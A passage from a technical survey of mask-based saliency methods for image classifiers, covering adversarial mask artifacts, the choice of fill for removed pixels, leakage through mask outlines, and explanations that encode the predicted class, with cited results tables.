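A better solution need not be a better explanation, however. In the linear example, the artifact has a lower objective than deleting the object, so a perfect optimiser would choose the artifact. Qi and colleagues expected this difficulty and added safeguards to I-GOS: a blurred fill, a smoothness penalty, and fresh random noise on the image at each of the 20 points. They then removed some of these in turn, again with VGG19:

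| Method | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.106 | 0.534 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| I-GOS without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| I-GOS without smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |

At full resolution, I-GOS without noise has almost the same insertion score as Fong and Vedaldi's method. The gain in this score therefore depends on the noise, and integrated gradients alone don't seem to reduce artifacts. Removing the smoothness penalty slightly improves the deletion score but makes the insertion score much worse, as one would expect if the search then found more artifacts. At 28 × 28, where the coarse mask already prevents some artifacts, I-GOS keeps most of its advantage without noise.

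In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask made with noise covered the full length of the animal's legs. The mask made without noise covered less of them, and Qi and colleagues suspect that breaking each leg somewhere was enough to lower the network's confidence. They also report a complete failure, in which the network didn't recognise the object until nearly all the pixels had been restored. In their experience, I-GOS tends to do badly when the network's prediction is wrong or its confidence is below 0.01.

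In 2021, the I-GOS team wrote that their method "tends to find *adversarial masks*", especially at high resolution. Its successor, iGOS++, also optimises the mask so that the region it marks produces a high class score when everything else is blurred. This raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at both 28 × 28 and 224 × 224.

Qi and colleagues treated a good insertion score as a sign that a mask is not adversarial. That inference is weaker when the method optimises the score itself. Zhang and McMillan's nested masks had the highest insertion scores of the methods they compared, yet the resulting maps were fragmented and noisy. The same optimisation could also produce a prediction of a chosen class from a completely black image. To find the source of the high scores, Zhang and McMillan identified the internal channels that supported the prediction on the original photograph and switched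 them off. In convolutional networks, the masks kept about 80% of their insertion score, so most of the score came from features other than those behind the original prediction.

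## What replaces the removed pixels

Every pixel of a masked image lies between its original value and the value of the fill, so the fill determines which patterns a mask can produce. For example, a photograph might show a sky with a uniform brightness of 0.8, and the fill might be black, with a brightness of 0. If the mask is 0.5 along a thin line and 1 everywhere else, the pixels on the line have a brightness of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The masked image shows a dark line across the sky, although neither the photograph nor the fill contains one.

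With other fills, the same mask gives different results:

| Fill | Brightness of the fill | Brightness of the line | Range a mask can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| White | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Blurred copy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 only |

A blurred copy of a uniform sky is the same uniform sky, so no mask can draw anything on it.

### The images a mask can reach

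For a fixed fill r, the images a mask can produce form a box with one dimension per pixel. The photograph is at one corner and the fill is at the opposite corner. The side for pixel i has length |xᵢ − rᵢ|, so where the fill matches the photograph, the side has zero length and the mask has no effect there. In a colour image, using a single mask value for each pixel restricts the possible images further. For example, over a black fill, a blue pixel can become any darker shade of the same blue, but it can't become red.

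Real skies have objects in front of them, and blurring spreads these objects slightly into the sky. Suppose a pole is 5 pixels wide and has a brightness of 0.1. Fong and Vedaldi's blur width of 10 pixels darkens the sky right next to the pole to about 0.67, so a mask can produce faint marks there. Thirty pixels away, the blurred sky differs from the original by less than half a brightness step in an 8-bit image. Sharp marks in open sky, like those in Fong and Vedaldi's example, therefore require a different fill, and their example used a constant one. They also report that constant and noise fills generally produce artifacts more easily than blur because those fills allow sharp colour contrasts.

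Blur gives less protection in textured areas. Grass looks very different from its blurred copy, so a mask can switch the texture on and off from one pixel to the next. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues ran Fong and Vedaldi's search with blur and with random colours, at four strengths of the size penalty. Both fills led to artifacts. Blur gave small patches and isolated pixels, while random colours gave lines away from the object.

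### Evidence that a fill leaves behind or adds

Blur is safe in smooth regions such as the sky because it can't change them, but for the same reason it can't remove them as evidence. A search with a blurred fill could therefore never show that a classifier relies on the sky's colour. Dabkowski and Gal make this point about seashores and mountains, whose large, smooth shapes survive blurring.

Blurring a photograph can leave considerable evidence of what it shows. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 2,000 photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly and blurred each one completely, with the usual width of 10. The classifier's average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for chance. If blurring a whole photograph leaves the score this high, a mask that brings it near zero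 must work in some other way, for example by leaving a rival object sharp or by drawing a pattern.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, by the I-GOS team, still recommends a blurred fill, because black or grey fills create borders around the deleted region that a network can pick up as strong features. The team warns that some earlier work blurred too weakly, and checks that the network's confidence on the blurred image is close to zero before starting a search.

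Agarwal and Nguyen also compared fills directly. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced it and asked a classifier for the species:

| What replaces the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting fills the hole with plausible content generated from its surroundings. It removes evidence better than blur or grey fills do, but not better than noise. Not all of the remaining accuracy comes from the fill, because the scenery and the outline of the hole can also hint at the species.

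A fill can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green fill, which a classifier may take for grass, raising the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar effect in LIME, which divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), greys out random sets of them and uses the classifier's scores to estimate how much each patch matters. For about a fifth of 100,000 greyed-out images made from 200 photographs, the classifier's top answer was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). In one photograph of a freight car, greying out parts of the background lowered the score for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there.

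### Random colours and random photographs

A search can only tune a mask to a fill that stays the same. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, formalise the alternative. They fix the mask, let the fill v vary over a chosen distribution, and consider the set of all images that can result:

{ m·x + (1 − m)·v, for every possible v }

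A good mask is small and keeps the network's output nearly constant over this set. An artifact then has to work with many fills, even though its appearance changes with the fill. The line in the sky, for example, has a brightness of 0.45 if the fill is 0.1 and 0.9 if the fill is 1, and it disappears if the fill is 0.8.

Dabkowski and Gal used this idea to train their masking network. They filled deleted regions with a blurred copy of the photograph in half the cases and with a random colour plus noise in the other half. They report that alternating the fills greatly improved the masks, because the network could no longer predict what a deleted region would look like, but they give no figures.

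Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, went further and filled the removed pixels with other photographs from the training set. Their method optimises a mask in a preservation game. At each of 2,000 steps, it draws 10 random photographs, places the kept pixels of the original on top of each one, and adjusts the mask to lower

average of −log P(c) + λ₁·(size of the mask) + λ₂·(total variation of the mask)

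where P(c) is the probability of the class being explained.

Replacing the removed pixels with a different random photograph at each step makes it harder for a mask to raise the class score through artifacts. The mask can't depend on a particular contrast with the background, because the background keeps changing. Each photograph also contains evidence for its own class, so a few strokes that suggest a barn against noise may not be enough against a sharp picture of a dog.

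The logarithm also heavily penalises a mask that fails on even a few photographs. Suppose a mask reaches a probability of 0.9 on nine photographs and 0.01 on the tenth. Its average probability is 0.81 and its average loss is 0.56. A mask that reaches only 0.6 on all ten has a lower average loss, 0.51, so the search selects it instead.

Gupta and colleagues found that their method did worse on their main tests when they used grey instead of random photographs as the fill. But random photographs have a weakness in data sets with few classes. With ten equally common classes, about one random photograph in ten shows the class in question, and when that photograph is the fill, even an empty mask scores well. The composites also look nothing like normal photographs, though Gupta and colleagues argue that trained networks generally cope well with masked images.

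### How FIDO uses an inpainter

A random photograph ignores the pixels around the hole. Chang and colleagues wanted a fill that takes them into account, so that the completed image looks like one the classifier might encounter. They start from the question of what the classifier would predict if it had never seen the removed pixels. The answer is an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

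P(c | kept pixels) = average of P(c | kept pixels, fill), over fills that are likely given the kept pixels

Nobody knows the true distribution of such fills, so the researchers approximate it with an inpainter, a network trained to fill holes in photographs. Their inpainter is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by producing images that a second network tries to tell from real ones.

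An inpainter needs to know exactly which pixels are missing, and a half-transparent pixel is neither missing nor present. Their method, FIDO, therefore optimises a probability for each pixel instead of a mask value. In the preservation game it works like this:

1. Give every pixel a probability θ of being kept, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of binary masks, keeping each pixel with its own probability.
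3. Let the inpainter fill the holes in each masked image.
4. Classify the completed images and compute the average of −log(P(c) / (1 − P(c))) plus λ times the number of kept pixels.
5. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent and return to step 2.

The paper's printed formula penalises removed pixels, which would favour large masks under its convention that 1 means kept. Chang and colleagues replace the random draws with a smooth approximation, whose values lie close to 0 or 1, so that they can compute a gradient. The search takes 300 rounds and about a minute per image, and the final probabilities serve as the explanation.

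FIDO limits artifacts partly by filling removed pixels with an inpainter. In an open sky, the inpainter will usually produce more sky, so removing pixels there changes little, as with blur. Unlike blur, the inpainter can replace an object with background instead of smearing it. The random masks also help because no single pattern of pixels appears in every draw. They help less towards the end of the search, once most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

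To separate the two effects, Chang and colleagues also combined the inpainter with Fong and Vedaldi's continuous mask, treating every pixel below a threshold as missing. They scored the results on 1,000 photographs with the saliency metric that Dabkowski and Gal had proposed. It takes the smallest rectangle that contains all the marked pixels, enlarges it to full size and classifies it. The score is

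log(area of the rectangle as a share of the image, but at least 0.05) − log P(c)

so lower is better. A rectangle that covers 20% of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39.

| Search | Fill | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous mask | blur | 1.097 |
| Continuous mask | random colours | 0.912 |
| Continuous mask | inpainted, best threshold | 0.535 |
| Continuous mask | inpainted, worst threshold | 1.426 |
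| FIDO | blur | 0.763 |
| FIDO | random colours | 0.784 |
| FIDO | inpainted | −0.092 |

Neither change achieves much alone. With a continuous mask, the inpainter can even make things worse, depending on the threshold.

On all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the GAN had the best saliency metric of six fills (−0.021) but was the worst at locating objects, with an error of 57.0%. Averaging the nearby kept pixels gave the lowest error of the six, 46.7%. A centred box drawn without looking at the photograph had an error of 46.9%, and its saliency metric of 0.414 was better than that of every fill except the GAN. Chang and colleagues reply that FIDO marks only the few pixels that matter, so its maps needn't match the large boxes that people draw around objects.

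Chang and colleagues measured artifacts more directly as the share of marked pixels outside the object's box, using 1,971 photographs. The GAN had the lowest share of the six fills. However, this measure also counts real context as an artifact. In a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, FIDO marked part of the net around the fish, and they suspect that the classifier uses the net.

### Which game suits an inpainter

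Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts in the deletion game than in the preservation game, especially when they filled the removed pixels with the average colour. They suspect deletion is too easy, because an image can move towards any of 999 other classes, whereas preservation has to support one particular class, so they used preservation for most of their experiments.

Agarwal and Nguyen came to the opposite conclusion with the same inpainter. In the deletion game, the inpainter replaces an object with background, which is what it was trained to do. In the preservation game, it has to generate a whole background around an object. When they tried this on 50 photographs of birds, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the background. Preservation is harder for the inpainter, while deletion makes the classifier easier to fool, so a better inpainter would weaken the objection to preservation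 but not necessarily the objection to deletion.

Agarwal and Nguyen added the inpainter to three existing methods. The first slides a patch across the image, and the second, LIME, samples masks at random. Only the third, MP2, optimises a mask. It is their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's search, with no size or smoothness penalty. It starts with nothing removed on a 28 × 28 grid, removes the two cells with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability falls to chance.

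| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

MP2 usually fills the removed pixels with blur, and the other two methods use grey. Lower scores are better throughout. Inpainting improves all six results, but it barely improves localisation for the optimised mask. Fong and Vedaldi's original search had a localisation error of 29.35%, so nearly all of the improvement to 24.03% comes from the simplified search rather than the inpainter. FIDO had an error of 27.9%. LIME with inpainting has the best deletion score, although LIME doesn't optimise a mask.

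In preliminary tests, Agarwal and Nguyen found that adding the inpainter to the original search didn't make its maps more accurate. This is consistent with the trouble Chang and colleagues had with thresholds, and suggests that an inpainter helps little when the search is built around half-transparent pixels.

### Newer inpainters and enlarged masks

Later work with better inpainters mostly avoids optimisation, probably partly because of the computing time. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of five days on one graphics processor for 50,000 images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, or about 9 seconds per image. FIDO needs 300 batches, and Chang and colleagues got poor results with fewer than four masks per batch. With four masks per batch, a search at this speed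 would take almost three hours per photograph.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues studied a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. Instead of optimising or sampling masks, they used a second network to outline the detected seals, then used Stable Diffusion to replace these regions with ice or water. The detector no longer found a seal in 36 of 44 photographs, which suggests that it relies on the animals and not on their surroundings. When the researchers placed the seals on 15 other backgrounds, including offices and cities, the detections disappeared in only 42 of 660 images, which supports this interpretation.

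Replacing seals with boats was less successful. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in half of those. This design is unlikely to produce artifacts because nobody optimises the mask against the detector, but it can only test regions that someone has chosen in advance.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) introduced LILI, which samples masks in the same way as LIME and fills them with an inpainter called LaMa. They chose LaMa over more realistic generators because LIME typically needs 1,000 filled images per explanation. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left narrow strips of them visible at its edges. LaMa used these strips to reconstruct the fruit almost perfectly.

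LILI remedies this by enlarging the mask. For each superpixel, it adds a square of a few pixels around every point on the outline. The mask for a sample combines all the enlarged superpixels that the sample removes. With the strips hidden, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background.

Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal responses to real and altered images. LILI had a distance of 6.7, against 30.5 for LIME when it filled removed superpixels with their average colour. LIME with the older inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen had used had a distance of 56.5, so inpainting is not always more realistic than flat colours.

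The explanations improved less. On 100 photographs, the average saliency metric was −1.63 for ordinary LIME, −1.77 for LILI without enlargement, −1.82 with 3 extra pixels and −1.69 with 8. Scores varied much more between photographs than between methods, so the best width is uncertain. LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for ordinary LIME, and its rankings of the ten most important superpixels agreed slightly less from run to run (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). With the older inpainter, the agreement was only 0.72. Agarwal and Nguyen, by contrast, found that inpainting made LIME more consistent, but they compared it with a grey fill and measured the similarity of whole maps.

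### When the inpainter restores the evidence

The rose hips illustrate a more general objection to inpainters. A mask might leave out a feature either because the classifier doesn't need it or because the inpainter can easily restore it. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) decided against an inpainter for this reason in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, giving the example of one that always adds a car when the image shows a traffic light.

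Suppose a classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.95 when a car is visible and 0.05 when none is, and traffic lights have no effect on its output. If the inpainter adds a car next to a traffic light in 90% of its fills, a mask that keeps only the traffic light gets an average of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The traffic light is smaller than the car, so the preservation game favours this mask. The explanation then marks the traffic light instead of the car, even though the classifier's output depends on the car.

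In a case of this kind from Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments, a patch covered part of the freight car and the inpainter completed the car. The score fell less as a result, which they count as an advantage of realistic fills. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and likewise rated a fill more highly if the classifier still recognised the object. Kolek and colleagues would see this behaviour as a reason for caution.

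One defence is that the restored evidence was never really missing, because if the rest of a photograph makes a car almost certain, removing the car's pixels removes little information. This is a fair answer to Chang and colleagues' question about pixels the classifier hasn't seen. But it fails for most people who look at an explanation mask, because they want to know which pixels the classifier used, and the knowledge that cars stand at traffic lights came from the inpainter.

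The deletion game offers some protection. MP2 keeps removing cells until the class probability falls to chance, so if the inpainter is still restoring the car, MP2 has to remove the traffic light as well. The mask would then include the car, but also a traffic light that affects only the inpainting.

LILI's enlarged masks help when the clue is a strip of the object itself, as with the rose hips. They don't remove clues elsewhere in the photograph, such as a traffic light, and a wide margin can erase neighbouring features that the classifier uses.

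Unrealistic fills have a drawback too. In their work on the rate-distortion framework, also from 2021, Kolek and colleagues warn that a network's response to images unlike its training data can corrupt an explanation, and they recommend inpainting as a safeguard. For their own image explanations, however, they chose random noise matched to the average and spread of the image's values, and accepted that the results would look unnatural. They made the same choice in 2022, arguing that an effective inpainter can make an explanation hard to interpret.

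Filling the removed area with random photographs avoids the problem of restored evidence because the choice of photograph doesn't depend on what the mask has kept. However, the outline of the mask remains visible and can itself carry information.

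## The shape of the mask as a signal

If a mask removes a pair of sunglasses from a portrait and fills the hole with black, the hole still has the shape of sunglasses. A classifier may then predict "sunglasses" from the positions of the removed pixels rather than from anything the mask has kept.

### Testing the effect of an outline

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) use the sunglasses to separate three effects of masking an object. The object's content disappears, a new colour takes its place, and the edge of that colour traces an outline. To estimate the effect of the outline, they compared two masks of the same area on images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. One mask covered the object exactly. They made the other, the "broken mask", by cutting the object mask into four quarters of 112 × 112 pixels and moving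 each to the opposite corner.

The broken mask destroys the outline but also uncovers parts of the object, which alone normally raises accuracy. The rise is therefore informative only when compared across masking methods, since each method uncovers the same parts. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60% with a grey fill and from 15% to 65% with another method, the smaller rise with grey suggests that the intact grey outline was already helping the classifier.

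Black and grey fills showed this pattern relative to layer masking, Balasubramanian and Feizi's alternative. The difference was large for classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks. However, sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey, so the hole resembles the object in colour as well as shape.

A hole can also resemble the wrong object. When holes were filled with black, ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. In a deletion game, such a hole would lower the class score by resembling another class, so the mask would seem to have removed more evidence than it had. A hole shaped like the original object has the opposite effect because it keeps the score up after the object is removed.

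Scattered holes cause a different problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi divided images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either at random or starting with the most important ones. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole process, where 1 would mean no errors at any stage:

| Masking method | Random patches first | Most important patches first |
|---|---|---|
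| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Removing the most important patches first should do more damage, but it did less when the patches were replaced with black or grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that scattered patches look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the most important patches usually form one connected area. An optimised mask with many separate holes could lower a class score in the same way, wherever the holes are.

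### How layer masking works

A flat-coloured hole has an edge, and the early layers of a convolutional network respond strongly to edges. Layer masking avoids this by passing the mask through the network along with the image:

1. Set the removed pixels to zero. Then give each removed pixel next to the kept area the average value of its kept neighbours, and continue inwards until this border is as wide as the layer's kernel (its grid of weights).
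2. Apply the layer to the result.
3. Compute a mask for the layer's output. A position counts as kept if the kernel covered at least one kept input there, and as removed otherwise.
4. Repeat these steps at the next layer, using the new mask.
5. Where a skip connection adds two paths together, keep only the positions that both paths mark as kept.
6. When the network averages over all positions near the end, average over the kept ones only.

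For example, a removed pixel whose kept neighbours have brightnesses of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 gets a brightness of 0.7. In a uniform sky, the border is exactly the same colour as the sky, so the layer detects no edge. The border may look like a blurred fill, but unlike a blurred copy of the photograph, it contains no traces of the removed object.

Balasubramanian and Feizi considered simpler versions. Filling the hole with zeros makes the first block of ResNet-50 produce a bright line along the hole's edge. Discarding every output near the edge would avoid the line, but the kept area would shrink at each layer and soon vanish.

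With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet without retraining when half of each image's patches were removed at random. The method also improved LIME's explanations. On 512 images divided into square patches, the similarity between LIME's scores and the object's true outline (1 is a perfect match) was 0.250 with layer masking, 0.078 with grey fill and 0.020 with black fill.

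These tests didn't include optimised masks. Layer masking is designed for masks that either keep or remove each pixel, so it would need to be modified for a gradient search over continuous mask values.

Training a network on images with grey patches is another option that solves only part of the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained this way and found it much more robust to large grey areas, but it still seemed to use the outline for some classes, including sunglasses and megaliths.

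### Feature information and mask information

A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs can use an outline if it resembles something in those photographs, but one trained on masked images can learn to use any regularity in the positions of the holes. This affects ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a common test of explanations. ROAR deletes the pixels in each image that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new classifier on the results, and treats a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the method found the right pixels.

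Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, break down the result of such a test. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, here in bits. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information about the class in the filled image, which limits the accuracy a new classifier can reach. On the right, the feature information I(C; x′ | M) is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask, and the mask information I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image. It is zero if the holes are plainly visible.

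They illustrate the problem with a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Suppose that both cases are equally common and that the mask removes the object completely:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Undetectable | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

With the grey fill, the new classifier can get every image right from the hole's position, so ROAR would rate a perfect mask as a complete failure.

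The effect is large on real images too. Rong and colleagues computed masks for CIFAR-10 with eight gradient-based methods, then trained classifiers on the masks without any pixel values. The best of these classifiers reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a fill that makes the holes harder to detect. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. With a flat fill, rankings of the eight methods had a correlation of −0.01 between tests that removed the most important pixels first and tests that removed the least important first. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61, which suggests that leaked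 mask information had caused much of the disagreement.

### Networks trained to output masks

The masks in that experiment revealed the class incidentally, because objects of one class tend to have similar shapes and positions. A network trained to produce masks could learn to reveal the class more systematically.

Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking network that takes a photograph and a class and outputs a mask in a single pass, processing more than a hundred photographs per second. Its training objective combines the preservation and deletion games.

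The network's size limits how closely it can tailor masks to single images. Optimising a separate mask for each of the 250,000 training photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels, would involve about 12.5 billion free values. Dabkowski and Gal compare their network's complexity to that of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, or one for every 500 mask values. The network therefore has to rely on rules that work for many photographs.

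*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) provides some evidence that the rules are simple. The paper's mask network has only two convolutional layers and takes the classifier's internal activations as input. When the network was trained on 10 photographs per class, its error in locating objects was only 0.7 percentage points higher than when it was trained on the full set for the same number of steps.

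Phang and colleagues still consider adversarial masks a risk when the classifier is fixed. They tested an earlier proposal to keep training the classifier on masked images, store 30 of its past versions and train the mask network against all of them. A pattern that fools one version then has to fool the others as well. In one comparison, this reduced the localisation error from 35.7% to 33.4%. But the resulting masks mark whatever any classifier might use, and Phang and colleagues warn that the masks may be inadequate for explaining a specific one.

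Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, kept the classifier fixed and trained a network to output a separate mask for every class. Its training objective rewards a correct classification of the kept region and an even spread of probabilities for the rest. It also limits the area of each mask and penalises rough edges. On photographs of cats, the classifier's average probability for "cat" was 73% without a mask, 61% with the cat mask and 6% with the dog mask. When they trained the same network with Dabkowski and Gal's objective, the probability was 73% with the cat mask and 59% with the dog mask, so those masks depended much less on the class. (Whether a dog mask can make the classifier report a dog is a separate question.)

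Stalder and colleagues' masks for trains often include the tracks, probably because most training photographs of trains show tracks and the classifier uses them. A general rule that includes the tracks could wrongly mark them in an unusual photograph where the classifier didn't need them.

A shared network can also learn a code, such as keeping a pixel in the top left corner for every cat and one in the top right for every dog. A search that starts afresh for each photograph can't establish such a code. The code only works if the classifier responds to it, which is unlikely for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. But a classifier trained on the masked images alongside the mask network can learn the code too.

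### Rectangles instead of digits

Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, produced such a code in an experiment on MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a mask network and a classifier together, with an objective that favours masked images containing little information about the original but enough to identify the class. They noticed that this objective has a loophole when there are two classes, because the mask can hide everything for one class and leave a single uninformative pixel for the other.

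The experiment used images of the digits 0 to 4, with four solid rectangles added to each. The learned masks kept some of the rectangles and often left out the digit altogether. Four rectangles that can each be visible or hidden allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, more than enough to distinguish five digits. The classifier's accuracy was about 99%, so accuracy alone did not reveal the problem.

Zhmoginov and colleagues then uncovered an additional random patch in each masked image. This can't remove any real evidence, because everything the mask had kept is still visible, but it can disrupt a code, for example by revealing a rectangle that should have been hidden. Accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five. After they trained the classifier further on images with random patches, the lowest accuracy for any digit was 70.3%.

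With random patches from the start, the masks concentrated on the digits, and accuracy stayed above 93% for all five. A code was no longer reliable during training, but the strokes of a digit still were.

Something similar happened with photographs of house numbers, where the task was to count the digits. When the masks were pushed hard to keep little information, they hid the digits and left their surroundings visible. The proportion of the image left visible was enough to predict the number of digits with 59% accuracy, only 3 points below the classifier that saw the masked image. Random patches again moved nearly all the masks back to the digits.

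Zhmoginov and colleagues also tried an objective that rewards only the information that the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which corresponds to Rong and colleagues' feature information. It worked on the images with rectangles, with an accuracy of 94%. On another data set, where the task was to detect an added patch, the optimisation satisfied the objective in an unintended way. The masks were almost the same for every image, but the average brightness of the visible pixels revealed the answer.

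Because the classifier and the masks trained together in these experiments, the results don't show that a code would arise with a classifier fixed beforehand.

### Explanations that encode the prediction

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the most extreme example. It studies methods that train two networks together, a selector that chooses pixels and a predictor that classifies the image from them. One of these methods, L2X, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The pixel's position can identify the digit if the selector uses a different position for each digit, whereas its brightness can't. Jethani and colleagues proved that selecting one pixel in this way is the best solution under the training objective when the image determines the class exactly, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and selecting more pixels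 incurs a larger penalty.

To detect these codes, they introduced EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images with randomly removed pixels. Since each pixel has a 50% chance of being kept whatever the image shows, the positions of the kept pixels carry no information about the class during training, and the classifier can't learn a code. They also built REAL-X, a method whose predictor trains on random masks in the same way. For comparison, BASE-X uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

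| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is more informative about the cause, because joint training makes a large difference even with the same optimisation procedure. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by how well the selected regions supported a diagnosis of an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X ranked last, with 3.57.

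The same problem arises with text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a selector that picks a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. The punctuation has no bearing on the prediction, but a classifier trained with the selector can recover the prediction perfectly from it.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) turns these examples into a general definition. An explanation encodes the class if knowing which pixels it selected helps to predict the class even when the values of those pixels are already known. In symbols, y depends on E_v given x_v, where y is the class, x_v is the values of a set of pixels v, and E_v is whether the explanation selected exactly that set.

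They use an image with three black-or-white pixels, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c is 1, the class equals a with a probability of 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with the same probability. The explanation shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. If we know only that a is 1, the probability of class 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, because c could be either 0 or 1. But if the explanation shows that a is 1, c must also be 1, and the probability rises to 0.9. The choice of pixel reveals the value of c, although c never appears in the explanation.

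This kind of encoding needs no artificial code, and it is hard to detect. ROAR gives the explanation its best possible score, because once the selected pixel is gone, the other two don't help predict the class. Phang and colleagues' masks passed ROAR with a steep fall in accuracy. This makes a simple positional code unlikely, since a new classifier could have learned it from the holes, but the masks could still leave out a feature like c.

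EVAL-X can also fail to detect this case. Among explanations limited to one pixel, it scores the one that encodes c higher than one that always shows c. Puli and colleagues therefore introduce a new test, STRIPE-X, which includes a direct measure of the dependence between the selection and the class. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks explanations without encoding above those with it. They also used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models had written for the sentiment of movie reviews.

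Even an ordinary mask can reveal the class it was computed for. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that an explanation computed for one class can leave out the evidence against it. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on the full discharge summary. If the explanation drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%. Similarly, a preservation game can hide the dog in a photograph of a cat and a dog when the class is "cat". They propose comparing the probabilities of all classes before and after masking, so that a mask also scores lower if it makes the classifier more confident than it was about the whole image.

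## Smooth and coarse masks

A mask can mislead a classifier through its outline, or through ripples, strokes and scattered holes, only if the search can produce those shapes. Most methods therefore restrict the shapes available to the search. The drawback is that a smooth or coarse mask can't mark every detail that a classifier might use.

Fong and Vedaldi combined several restrictions in one objective for the deletion game:

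λ₁·Σᵢ(1 − mᵢ) + λ₂·Σ|mᵢ − mⱼ|^β + average of f(e_τ) over random shifts τ

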